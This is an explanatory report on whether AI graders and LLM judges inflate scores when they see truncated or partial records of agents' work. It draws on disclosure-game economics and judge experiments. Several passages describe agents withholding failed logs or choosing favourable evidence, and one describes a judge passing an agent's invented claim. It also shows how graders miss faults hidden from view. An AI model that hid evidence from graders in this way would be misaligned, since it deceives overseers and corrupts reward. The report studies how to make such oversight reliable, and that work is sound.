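# Do AI graders inflate scores when they see only partial evidence of the work?

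## What is an AI grader, and what evidence can it be missing?

An AI grader is a model that scores a piece of work or decides whether it passes. The work usually comes from another model, and may be an answer, a program, or the record of what an agent did. An agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for instance by searching a database or issuing a payment. Developers turned to AI graders because human marking is slow and expensive, and fixed rules handle open-ended work poorly. But a grader can assess only the material it receives, which for an agent is often a fraction of what happened. Missing material might raise grades, lower them, or leave the average unchanged while making each grade less reliable. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have produced mixed results, partly because they measure different things.

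### What a grader takes in and returns

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to read some work and return a verdict. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the work, C is the accompanying context, such as a marking scheme or reference answer, and ŷ is the verdict. Apart from what the model learned in training, x and C are the only evidence the judge has. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists four forms of verdict: numerical scores, yes-or-no answers, choices between two candidates and selections from a longer list.

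A reward model returns a bare number. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction. Developers take a language model, add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into a score r, and train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. The training assumes

P(response 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

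where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the scores enters, so adding ten points to every response changes nothing. A reward model's score of 7 is therefore neither generous nor harsh on its own; it needs another score from the same model beside it. Lambert also treats prompted judges as a kind of reward model, and the word "grader" covers both.

On benchmarks, AI graders stand in for expert markers. *PaperBench* (2025) asks agents to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch, and marking one attempt by hand took experts tens of hours. An LLM judge can mark an attempt for about $66. Submissions are often too long for the judge to read in full, so it ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ten.

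Companies also use graders to score agents already in use. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) describes LiteTrajEval, which compresses each agent's log to a fixed number of characters before a judge scores it. In training, the grader's verdict becomes the reward. The judge in *ParaAgent* (2026) receives the user's task, the tool results and the final answer, and its verdicts set an answer reward of up to 1.5 points. An answer earns zero at best if the tool results do not support its claims. A mistaken pass does more harm in training than on a leaderboard, because training makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward.

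Scalable oversight means supervising AI work that people cannot fully check themselves. Using an AI grader is perhaps the simplest method, since a person relies on its verdict instead of reading the work. This makes sense only if the verdicts are accurate on work the person hasn't read. People most want help with long runs, which are also the most likely to exceed the grader's input limit. Long runs may be harder to grade even when the grader sees all of them. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had reward models and LLM judges choose the better of two agent runs, and accuracy fell sharply on long ones.

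### A refund without the eligibility check

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses a simulated support desk to test LLM judges. In one case, a customer asks a support agent for a full-price refund. Under the written procedure, the agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for the item, confirm that the order is eligible, refund the authorised amount and reply. The agent does everything except confirm eligibility, and the payment tool issues the refund anyway because it doesn't require that check. The order happened to be eligible, so the right customer gets the right amount, and the reply is identical to the one a careful agent would have sent.

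The trajectory is the full record of the run: messages, tool calls, tool results and final reply. Mohammadi writes it as τ = (g, s₀, …, s_{T−1}, a), where g is the customer's request, a is the reply, and each step s consists of a thought, a tool call and its result. The view is the part of the trajectory and its surroundings that the grader sees. A grader that sees all of τ can notice the missing check. If it sees only (g, a), the careful run and the careless run give it the same input, so however capable it is, it must treat them alike, apart from some randomness.

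The environment state is what is true in the files, database or website after the run, regardless of what the agent's reply claims. It does not help the grader with this refund, because the database shows the correct amount going to the correct customer in both runs. It would help if the agent had sent the same reply but refunded the wrong amount, or had announced a refund that never went out (a false success).

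Whether the careless run counts as failed work depends on the criterion. A grader told to check only whether the customer received the right money is correct to pass it, but a grader told to check the procedure as well should not pass it.

### How evidence goes missing

Length limits are the most visible cause of missing evidence. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared ways of scoring agents on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers under a written policy. The main LLM judge received at most 600 characters of each tool result, and when a transcript ran past 12,000 characters, the software kept only the beginning and end. Of the 120 episodes that people also labelled, 57 exceeded the 12,000-character limit. The method in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) instead drops the oldest steps first once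 the input passes 8,192 tokens (word fragments), but always keeps the task description.

The choice of rule matters. In a long refund case, the eligibility check comes in the middle, so head-and-tail trimming could delete it from a careful run and make that run look just like the careless one. LiteTrajEval instead keeps a short entry for every step and removes repeated output, so some record of the check should remain. In *PaperBench*, the omissions depend on the judge's own prediction of which files are relevant.

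Developers often give a judge only the request and the final reply, according to Mohammadi, and the two refund runs look the same to a judge that sees only those. A live monitor can see the steps so far but not the ones that follow. The judges in *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing graders of agents, for example, score each step using only the information the agent had at that moment. Such a judge could catch the refund going out unchecked, but it would have to decide before the agent writes its reply.

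Software that prepares the grader's input can also drop evidence accidentally. Some of Im's agents needed approval from a verifier model before changing any data. The verifier saw a digest containing the first 800 characters of each of the latest 20 messages, or of only 8 messages if the total passed 6,000 characters. In one retail episode, the order's status appeared at character 950 of a tool result, so the digest omitted it. The verifier rejected a legitimate change five times, repeating from the second rejection on that the status "is not confirmed by the conversation." In another episode, the digest omitted the step in which the customer proved their identity. Missing evidence made the grader harsher in these cases. Im traced only these two episodes and did not measure how much of the overall result the defect explains, but 59.4% of retail tool results were longer than 800 characters,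 so the digest could often have lost evidence. The packets for the human annotators had a similar truncation bug, which Im fixed before they began.

Graders can also miss evidence that no transcript contains. You et al. point to files, database records, the results of running code and live web pages, all of which can contradict a log that looks complete. Some graders have tools to inspect this evidence, but those without them may still be required to give a verdict. For example, one judge prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026), for tasks on graphical interfaces, supplies the instruction and the trajectory and allows only TRUE or FALSE as an answer. Training pipelines can sometimes check the evidence without relying on the judge. *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that combines a judge's assessment with direct checks on the database or environment.

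Finally, a criterion may be impossible for anyone to verify at grading time. Suppose the refund agent adds that the money will arrive within five working days. No existing record can show whether it will. In a milder version of the problem, a standard exists but people have no agreed way of applying it. Im's two annotators read the same policy document and met to align their criteria, yet they agreed on policy compliance in only 74.2% of episodes, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.306. In other cases, the people who could settle the matter have not yet done so. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, had five judges score an AI coach for dental hygiene students before any expert had graded its answers. They could compare the judges only with one another, and they point out that judges that share a bias can agree and be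 wrong. Restoring a trimmed transcript would not help in any of these cases.

### Cut views and unfinished work

Suppose the refund agent reads the policy and then stops. The customer has no refund and no reply, so the agent deserves a low grade. Now suppose the agent finished the job, but the logging software stopped recording after the agent read the policy. The two transcripts can be identical, and unless something in the input marks the cut, the grader can't tell whether the agent stopped working or the rest of its work wasn't recorded.

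Studies of truncated material therefore need careful interpretation. *BabelJudge* (2026) tests judges by damaging good trajectories, in one variant by cutting them off at the midpoint, and counts the judge as correct when it prefers the undamaged one. This is a fair test of whether a judge notices unfinished work, but it doesn't show how a judge should treat a finished run when it sees only half of it. The same limit applies to DeShong and colleagues' comparison of two coaching models, in which one led in 29 of 35 combinations of judge and metric. They warn that the lead depends partly on truncated responses from the other model. Those responses were themselves incomplete, so low scores for them would not show how a judge reacts to a partial view.

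### Inflation, false passes and discrimination

Inflation means that the same grader gives the same work a higher score, or more passes, under a partial view than under a fuller one. Grading the same runs under both views is enough to measure inflation, even if no one knows which runs succeeded. A false pass is a passing verdict on work that failed. Counting false passes requires only one view, but someone must know which runs failed. Discrimination is the share of faulty runs that a grader flags minus the share of sound runs that it flags. It is 1 when the grader flags every faulty run and no sound ones, and 0 when it flags both at the same rate.

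The counts in the table are invented. A grader first judges 100 sound runs and 100 faulty ones with more of the evidence available, and the remaining rows show three ways its verdicts might change when it sees less.

| View and result | Sound runs passed | Faulty runs passed (false passes) | All passes | Inflation | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller view | 90 | 10 | 100 | n/a | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 |
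| Partial view, generous | 100 | 20 | 120 | +20 | 0.80 − 0.00 = 0.80 |
| Partial view, blind | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 |
| Partial view, blind and harsh | 20 | 20 | 40 | −60 | 0.80 − 0.80 = 0 |

The generous grader gives 20 more passes than before but separates good work from bad just as well. The blind grader shows no inflation, so a study that reported only average pass rates would miss that its verdicts are now no better than chance. The harsh grader gives as many false passes as the generous one but is useless for telling runs apart. Real graders can come close to the harsh one. In Mohammadi's test, a small judge flagged 397 of 400 runs, including both sound and faulty ones.

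Discrimination has a particular claim to attention when the aim is to compare agents. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, discuss it under its statistical name, Youden's J. If a share x of an agent's runs is faulty, and the grader flags faulty runs at rate t and sound runs at rate f, then the fault rate it reports is

y = t·x + f·(1 − x).

If two agents' true fault rates differ by Δx, their reported rates differ by (t − f)·Δx, the grader's discrimination times the true gap. Suppose the agents have true fault rates of 10% and 30%. The grader with the fuller view reports 18% and 34%, a gap of 16 points. The generous grader reports 8% and 24%, which are both too low but have the same gap. The blind grader reports 50% for both agents.

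Accuracy can hide this. In one of Collot and colleagues' examples, 83 of 1,000 responses break a rule. Judge A catches 63 of them and wrongly flags 133 others, while Judge B catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. B is more accurate (90% to 85%), but A has the higher J (0.61 to 0.49) and is the better choice for ranking models. Someone who has to deal with each false alarm by hand might still reasonably prefer B. Generosity also matters in itself outside rankings. If a pass releases a payment, 20 false passes are worse than 10, however well the judge discriminates between good and bad work.

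A false-pass rate also depends on its denominator, which can be all episodes or only the failed ones. Im reports that the main judge, when grading whether the agent handled the task correctly, had a false-pass rate of 39.9% and a false-fail rate of 1.8%. The two rates add up to the judge's total disagreement with the human labels, so both must be shares of all episodes. About 43% of episodes were failures by those labels, so the judge passed roughly 92% of the failed episodes.

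## What would an ideal grader do with missing evidence?

To tell whether a partial view has inflated a score, one needs to know what the score should have been under that view. The usual standard is calibration. A grader is calibrated if 70% of the runs it scores at 0.7 succeeded, 40% of the runs it scores at 0.4 succeeded, and so on. An ideal grader is calibrated and also uses everything in its view. If Y is 1 for a run that succeeded and 0 for one that failed, and V is the view, its score is

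G(V) = E[Y | V],

the chance of success given what the grader can see. The law of total expectation then fixes the average score:

E[ E[Y | V] ] = E[Y].

The right-hand side does not mention V. However much or little the ideal grader sees, its average score equals the true success rate.

### Evidence lost at random

If 70 of 100 runs succeed, an ideal grader with complete logs gives those 70 runs a score of 1 and the other 30 a score of 0, so the mean is 0.70. If all the logs are deleted and the grader has only the 70% success rate for such runs, it gives every run 0.7, and the mean is still 0.70. The 30 failures gain 0.7 each and the 70 successes lose 0.3 each, so the total gain and the total loss are both 21 points. A study of only the failed runs would report severe inflation, and a study of only the successful runs would report severe deflation, although the grader made no mistake.

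Most graders see something between these extremes. Suppose the grader sees only the final replies from 100 runs, and 60 of them quote a confirmation number. Of those 60 runs, 54 succeeded, as did 16 of the other 40. The ideal grader gives each run in the first group 0.9 and each run in the second 0.4, so the mean is again (54 + 16)/100 = 0.70. The same reasoning applies to a grader that marks quality on a scale of 1 to 10, provided the mark is the quality it expects.

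This works only if the grader has the right base rate, which matters more when there is less evidence. A grader that wrongly assumes 90% of runs succeed will still score every run correctly from a complete log. Without logs, it gives every run 0.9, and the mean score rises from 0.70 to 0.90. If it assumes 50% instead, the mean falls to 0.50. Random loss of evidence can therefore move a real grader's average in either direction, depending on the base rate it assumes.

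### What a forced verdict does

Many graders must give a pass or fail. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best rule is to pass any run with a better than even chance of success. The ideal grader with no logs then passes all 100 runs, because each has a 70% chance. If only 30 of the 100 had succeeded, it would pass none. The pass rate is 30 points above the true success rate in the first case and 30 points below it in the second, even though the grader's probability estimates are correct in both.

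The table applies the same rule to the three views of the 70-success example.

| What the ideal grader sees | Mean score | Runs passed | False passes | Sound runs failed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete log | 0.70 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Final reply only | 0.70 | 60 | 6 | 16 | 0.57 |
| Nothing | 0.70 | 100 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the log but keeping the reply lowers the pass rate from 70 to 60. Removing the reply as well raises it to 100. Discrimination falls at each step, and false passes rise. So a change in the pass rate alone is weak evidence about whether a grader handles missing material badly.

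The grader could keep the pass rate at about 70% by passing each unseen run with probability 0.7. But it would then grade only 58 of 100 runs correctly (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58), while passing every run would get 70 right. A grader that has to answer yes or no, with no option to decline, can't have both the highest accuracy and an accurate pass rate.

The threshold for passing a run depends on the relative harm of a false pass and a false fail. If a false pass does four times as much harm, the grader should pass a run only when its chance of success exceeds 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. With no logs, each run has a 0.7 chance of success, so the grader fails all 100, including the 70 good ones. A harsh verdict on unseen work can therefore be as rational as a generous one. If a study's instructions don't specify how harmful each error is, the grader has to guess.

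Someone who chooses what the grader sees can exploit the pass threshold even if the grader is perfectly calibrated. Suppose 30 of 100 runs succeed, and the evidence shown makes 41 of the failures obvious while the other 29 look just like the successes. Each of the 59 runs that look alike has a 30/59, or 51%, chance of success, so the grader passes all of them. Its mean score is still 0.30, but its pass rate is 59%. Economists study this kind of design as Bayesian persuasion.

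### Evidence hidden by choice

So far, whether a log was missing has been unrelated to whether the run succeeded. Now suppose that all 30 failures and 14 of the 70 successes have hidden logs. The 56 visible logs all show success. Only 14 of the 44 runs with hidden logs succeeded, so the ideal grader gives each of those runs 14/44, or about 0.32. Its mean score is (56 + 14)/100 = 0.70. The law of total expectation still holds because the grader treats the absence of a log as part of the view.

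A grader that overlooks this and still gives each hidden run 0.7 reports an average of (56 + 44 × 0.7)/100 = 0.87, against a true rate of 0.70. Unlike the forced verdicts above, this is an error in the grader's probability estimate, and it raises the average as well as the scores of the failures. If the verdict must be pass or fail, this grader passes all 100 runs, while the ideal grader passes only the 56 it can see and so fails 14 sound runs.

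A grader can also be wrong to mark runs down because their logs are missing. If 44 logs had vanished at random, about 31 of those runs would be successes, and the right score for each missing run would be 0.7. A grader that gave each one 0.32 would report an overall mean of 0.53 instead of 0.7.

| Why 44 logs are missing | Mean if each missing log scores 0.7 | Mean if each scores 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
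| Lost at random | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Hidden by all 30 failures and 14 successes | 0.87 | 0.70 |

What matters is how much more often failures lack a log than successes do. In odds form, Bayes' rule gives

odds of success given no log = (0.7 / 0.3) × (h_s / h_f),

where h_s is the share of successes without a log and h_f the share of failures without one. When the two shares are equal, the missing log is neutral. In the example they are 0.2 and 1, which gives odds of 0.47, or a probability of 0.32.

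The shares can differ even if nobody means to hide anything. If a length limit cuts long transcripts, and long runs fail more often, then a cut transcript is evidence of failure, even though the software cut it without regard to the outcome. Evidence is therefore missing "at random" only if its absence is unrelated to success.

### The argument that silence is bad news

In the example, 14 successes lacked visible logs, and the grader needed to know that number. Economists have studied what happens when one party holds the evidence and chooses what to show, and the other party knows this. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller whose box could hold from zero to 100 apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with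 three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. If the seller says "at least six", the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Buyers assume the worst quality consistent with what they have been told, so the seller does best to tell them everything. Economists call this unravelling.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each one. If the buyer understands the salesman's strategy, no report can leave the buyer with a higher estimate of quality than full disclosure would. The proof uses the law of total expectation, which also governs the ideal grader. Because the salesman can always report everything, the report he chooses must leave the buyer's estimate at least as high as the full data would. If it left the estimate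 strictly higher for some products, the buyer's estimates would exceed true quality on average, which the law rules out.

Of the 100 runs, 14 succeeded but have missing logs. Each scores 0.32 and could score 1 with its log, so by this argument there is an incentive to show it. If all 14 logs are shown, only failed runs have missing logs, and a missing log should score 0. The grader then separates successful runs from failed ones perfectly, even though it never sees a failed run's log.

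The conclusion depends on strong conditions. What the seller discloses must be true and easy to check, and disclosing it must cost almost nothing. The buyer must also know that the seller has the information. In Grossman's example, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom says explicitly that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

Later work relaxes these conditions. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's earnings. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) traces back to Dye and to Jung and Kwon (1988) a line of models in which unravelling fails because the audience is unsure what the sender is able to disclose. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds that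 a common theme in such models is that the sender cannot prove she has no evidence.

The 32% example has this structure. Suppose faulty software loses 20% of all logs regardless of outcome, and the grader cannot tell a lost log from a withheld one. Then 14 successful runs and 6 failed runs have no log to show. Agents show the logs from the other 56 successes and withhold those from the other 24 failures. That leaves 44 runs without a visible log, of which 14, or 32%, succeeded. No agent has a reason to change its choice, since an agent with a successful log gets 1 by showing it and an agent with a failed log gets 0.32 by withholding it. A missing log is evidence of failure here but not proof, and the 14 successful runs whose logs were lost score lower than they should.

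Costs of disclosure can also stop the unravelling, as *Covert learning and disclosure* notes with reference to work by Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983). Suppose that showing a log costs an agent the equivalent of 0.4 points. If everyone stays silent, each run scores 0.7, while an agent that showed a perfect log would net only 0.6. Nobody shows anything, and silence carries no information at all. (With the same cost, there is another stable outcome in which every success pays to show its log.)

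Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N pieces of data, much like a grader with an input limit. In equilibrium, the salesman shows the k most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that every piece left out is no better than the worst one shown. So if an agent with 30 test results may choose which ten to submit, the grader should assume that the other twenty are no better than the worst of the ten. If the grader's own software picked the ten at random instead, they would be a fair sample of the thirty.

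The analogy with salesmen is weaker when the agent doesn't choose what the grader sees. In most of the cases described so far, developers or their software made that choice. Treating missing evidence as a sign against the agent is then unjustified, unless the cuts happen to fall more heavily on failures. The verifier that rejected a legitimate order change because of a trimmed digest made this mistake. Suspicion is more justified when an agent writes its own summary or chooses which files to submit, and more still if training has taught the agent to hide evidence. A grader that receives only a transcript may be unable to tell which of these situations it is in, but the system's designer usually can, and could put that information in the prompt.

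### How people treat silence

People draw the sceptical inference less often than the theory predicts. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had volunteers play a simple game in which a sender could reveal or withhold private information. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about withheld information, in both their stated beliefs and their actions. In terms of the table above, their estimates fell between the correct 0.70 and the 0.87 that full trust would give.

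Jin and colleagues found that players were not sceptical enough when they lacked repeated feedback. That condition may matter for graders, because a prompted judge typically scores one run after another without learning how any of them turned out.

*Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) starts from the same finding, that in earlier experiments with a single relevant attribute, senders often withheld bad news and receivers stayed too optimistic about it. It then studies products with several attributes, which are closer to an agent's run, where one step can be sound and another faulty. In the experiments described in Harvard Business Review's *Missing Product Information Doesn't Bother Consumers as Much as It Should*, people were too forgiving of deliberate non-disclosure, and even those who noticed it might not suspect a motive unless something flagged it strongly.

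Psychologists study a related problem called omission neglect, which is insensitivity to missing information. It can occur even when the sender has nothing to hide. In *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues ran three experiments on why consumers often take little account of how many attributes they have been told about. A person who knows two facts about a camera should hold a more moderate opinion than one who knows ten, but evaluations based on limited information tend to be more extreme and more confident than the information warrants.

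Omission neglect makes scores more extreme, which can mean lower as well as higher. The grader that sees only final replies should give 0.9 to 60 runs and 0.4 to the other 40. If it judges each reply as though it were the whole run, it might instead give 1 to the first group and 0 to the second, for a mean of 0.60, below the correct 0.70. If all 100 replies had sounded equally confident, the same habit would have produced a mean of 1.00. Omission neglect should therefore inflate scores when the visible part of the work is flattering and deflate them when it is not, whereas trusting silence too much inflates scores whenever bad runs are more likely than good ones to be hidden.

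Pointing out the gap doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge*, Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney (2026) describe how consumers who detect an omission frequently fill it with an inference. The inference then feels like knowledge, which makes them less uncertain and more confident. A grader would fail in a similar way if it noticed that the eligibility check was missing from a refund transcript, assumed that the agent must have done it, and scored the run as if the check were on record.

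### Language models in disclosure games

There is little direct evidence on whether language models share these habits. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, had models play the court in criminal trials taken from the records of London's Old Bailey. The models received the evidence in three rounds, with the items most favourable to the prosecution either first or last, and had to state how strongly they believed the defendant was guilty. When large models were given no instruction on how to update their beliefs, those beliefs correlated moderately with the output of Bayes' rule, and the order of the evidence made only a limited difference. Small models did worse. But the models had seen all the evidence by the end of every trial, so the experiment shows how they weigh the evidence they are given and doesn't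 test how they treat missing evidence.

One of the updating rules in that study, Grether's α-β model, does help to describe partial scepticism. It raises the prior to the power α and the strength of the new evidence to the power β. With both at 1 it is Bayes' rule, and with β below 1 the person or model underreacts to evidence. In the hidden-logs example, if α stays at 1 and β is 0.5 for the fact that a log is missing, the odds of success become (0.7/0.3) × √0.2 = 1.04, a probability of 51%. This grader has lowered its estimate for the hidden runs from 70%, but its mean is 0.78. If it must pass or fail each run, it passes all 44 hidden ones, as would a grader that ignored the missing logs.

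*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) comes closer to testing how a model treats omitted information. In its game, MixTalk, one model is given the true attributes of a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car and writes a message about them. It may lie, exaggerate or leave attributes out. A second model reads the message, checks a few claims with tools, losing points for using them, and estimates every attribute, including those the message omitted. Five models released in 2025 played both roles, in a small version with 12 attributes and a large one with 24.

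One of their measures, called pessimism, records how far the receiver's estimates of omitted attributes fall below the average it should expect beforehand, weighted by each attribute's importance. In the small game, all five receivers were slightly pessimistic, scoring from 0.03 to 0.10. In the large game, Kimi-K2-Thinking, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and GPT-4.1-mini scored between −0.02 and 0.00, so on balance they treated omissions as neutral, even though senders left out more. The weighted share omitted ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 in the large game, compared with 0.08 to 0.52 in the small one.

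These figures don't show that the receivers were too trusting. Senders pay for each claim they make, so they may leave out an attribute just to save that expense, which would give a receiver less reason to be suspicious. The pessimism score also compares the receiver's estimate with the prior average, but it should use the true values of the attributes that senders chose to omit.

Mahmud and colleagues also ran a variant closer to Grossman's and Milgrom's setting, with Grok-4.1-Fast as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver. The receiver automatically learned the true value of anything the sender disclosed. The sender largely stopped lying and began revealing only the favourable attributes, as the human senders had. The receiver was more pessimistic about silence in the opposite variant, where it could verify nothing, although by the classical argument silence should look worst when disclosures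 are verified. But the opposite variant also made claims free, which gave senders less reason to leave anything out, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the receiver misread silence or responded sensibly to the change in costs.

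## Do scores rise when an agent's steps are hidden or cut out?

The most direct test is to show one grader the same runs with and without the steps. Mohammadi built such a test using the simulated support desk from the refund example. A fixed script handled 100 refund requests correctly. A second program created 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six faults, by changing one step of a correct run and replaying the result in the simulator. Each run's label is therefore known exactly, and each faulty run can be compared with the correct run it came from.

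Four of the faults leave the wording of the final reply unchanged. In these, the agent looks up the order a second time instead of reading the policy, requests the policy for an invented product code, skips the eligibility check, or refunds the full price when a restocking fee applies. In the other two, the reply changes because the agent either stops early and sends a holding message or adds a promise with no basis, such as that a courier will collect the item tomorrow.

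Qwen2.5, a 14-billion-parameter model from 2024, judged all 400 runs under two set-ups. In one, it had to judge the reply after seeing only the request and the reply. In the other, it saw every step and had to check each one against the procedure. Mohammadi reports how many runs the judge flagged as faulty, and the table counts the rest as passes.

| Type of run | Runs | Passed with reply only | Passed with all steps |
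|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 100 | 67 | 100 |
| Order looked up again, policy unread | 50 | 33 | 0 |
| Policy requested for an invented product | 50 | 33 | 0 |
| Refund without the eligibility check | 50 | 13 | 0 |
| Refund of an unauthorised amount | 50 | 12 | 0 |
| Stopped early | 50 | 0 | 2 |
| Invented promise in the reply | 50 | 25 | 41 |
| All runs | 400 | 183 | 143 |

When the judge couldn't see the steps, it passed 91 of the 200 runs whose faults did not show in the reply, up from none when it could. Passes among the 100 sound runs fell from 100 to 67. Total passes rose from 143 to 183, but three quarters of the runs in this set are faulty, which is far from typical.

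The reply-only judge could not distinguish the four hidden faults from sound work, although it flagged between 34% and 76% of the cases of each fault. In 151 cases, the test set also included the sound original. The judge received identical input for both versions and gave them the same verdict every time.

Comparing the overall rates would have hidden this. The judge flagged 55% of the hidden faults and 33% of the sound runs, an apparent discrimination of 0.22, but that gap comes from the kinds of request involved. The judge flagged 23 of 34 sound runs that ended in a refund, but none of the 50 in which the agent correctly passed an expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer request to a person. Two of the hidden faults can occur only where a refund is due, so they appeared in replies that the judge tended to flag anyway. Comparing each faulty run with its own original removes this distortion.

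Invented promises are an exception to the general pattern, because the judge passed more of them when it saw all the steps. Its discrimination was similar in both set-ups, at 0.16 with only the reply and 0.18 with all the steps. The reply-only judge flagged more of these runs mainly because it flagged more replies of all kinds. In one run, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record. The judge checked all six steps, found them in order, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

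### The view and the instruction

The two set-ups gave the judge different tasks as well as different evidence. The reply-only prompt also included the safeguard "Not being able to see the steps is not evidence of a failure" and told the judge not to flag a run just because it couldn't verify a step. By the reasoning about lost logs, this is the right advice, because Mohammadi, not the agent, removed the steps. Even with this advice, the judge failed a third of the sound runs.

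Mohammadi ran every combination of view and instruction to separate their effects, and added 41 more sound originals so that every fault was paired with one. Mohammadi published the predictions before the runs began.

| What the judge saw | What it had to do | Sound runs passed (of 141) | Discrimination, reply unchanged | Discrimination, reply changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 109 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
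| Reply only | Check each step | 119 | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| All steps | Judge the reply | 141 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| All steps | Check each step | 141 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The judge's verdicts depended mostly on whether it saw the agent's steps. When the judge was told to assess only the reply, adding the steps raised its passes on sound runs from 109 to 141 and cut its passes on runs with hidden faults from roughly three quarters to 31%. The prompt that included the steps omitted the line about unseen steps, which would not have applied. For faults visible in the reply, adding the steps made no measurable difference.

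The judge's instructions mattered for the less serious faults. A judge that saw the steps but was told to assess the reply still caught all 100 refunds that were unchecked or for the wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 invented product codes and 6 of the 50 repeated order look-ups. When told to check each step, it caught the rest too. The same instruction didn't help a judge that couldn't see the steps.

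This second experiment also showed that a software update can change a judge's verdicts. Mohammadi ran the first tests in August on one version of Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own computer, and the new ones in October on a later version. The model weights, prompts and runs were the same, and the settings excluded random sampling. The judge that saw all the steps repeated its August verdict on 392 of the 400 runs, but the reply-only judge did so on only 289. The reply-only judge's pass rate on the hidden faults rose from between 24% and 66%, depending on the fault, to between 74% and 80%, and its passes on the same 100 sound runs rose from 67 to 77. The routine update had made this judge more lenient, but its discrimination on the hidden faults stayed at zero. A team that watched only the pass rate could have mistaken the change for an improvement in its agents.

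Real agents may not fail in the way these edited runs do. When Mohammadi ran the same 14B model as the support agent for 60 episodes, a rule-based check found 13 failures, all of them early stops, which are visible in the reply. The reply-only judge passed 2 of the 13 failed runs and 29 of the other 47. The judge that saw the steps and had to check them passed 7 of the 13 and 43 of the 47. Hiding the steps therefore made the judge harsher on both groups, and if anything it separated them slightly better, with a gap in pass rates of 0.46 against 0.38. The sample is tiny, the check cannot detect two of the six fault types, and the model was grading its own work. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat the 91 hidden faults as a forecast for real agents. The edited runs also hide some errors artificially. When the simulated agent refunds too much, its reply still quotes the correct amount,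 whereas the live agent stated the sum it had actually refunded in all 20 of its refund replies.

### Steps that looked blank

In *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which steps were left out by accident. Their software for converting recorded runs into text for the judge copied the agent's messages and the tool results but omitted the separate field that holds the agent's tool calls. Agents often write no message when they call a tool, so 53 of the 60 steps the judges had to assess looked blank.

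The 60 steps came from 30 runs in two existing benchmarks. Each run supplied one step labelled by the benchmark as the start of an error, and one earlier step that was correct. The judge had to say whether each step was wrong or counterproductive, and could answer yes, no or "cannot decide". It judged each step twice, and Xia and colleagues counted a step as flagged only when both answers were yes. They then restored the tool calls and repeated the test. They also varied whether the judge saw the run only up to the step being judged or all the way to the end.

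The table shows how many steps out of 30 were flagged before and after the calls were restored. The discrimination figures were calculated for this report from those counts.

| Judge and view | Error steps flagged | Correct steps flagged | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, cut at the step | 2 → 20 | 0 → 2 | 0.07 → 0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, cut at the step | 22 → 19 | 15 → 9 | 0.23 → 0.33 |
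| GPT-5.6 Luna, cut at the step | 22 → 20 | 23 → 7 | −0.03 → 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, cut at the step | 8 → 21 | 7 → 9 | 0.03 → 0.40 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, cut at the step | 21 → 19 | 17 → 7 | 0.13 → 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 5, whole run | 17 → 22 | 2 → 2 | 0.50 → 0.67 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, whole run | 13 → 18 | 6 → 3 | 0.23 → 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, whole run | 12 → 21 | 8 → 5 | 0.13 → 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, whole run | 9 → 15 | 4 → 3 | 0.17 → 0.40 |
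| Qwen3.6 27B, whole run | 18 → 16 | 15 → 4 | 0.10 → 0.40 |

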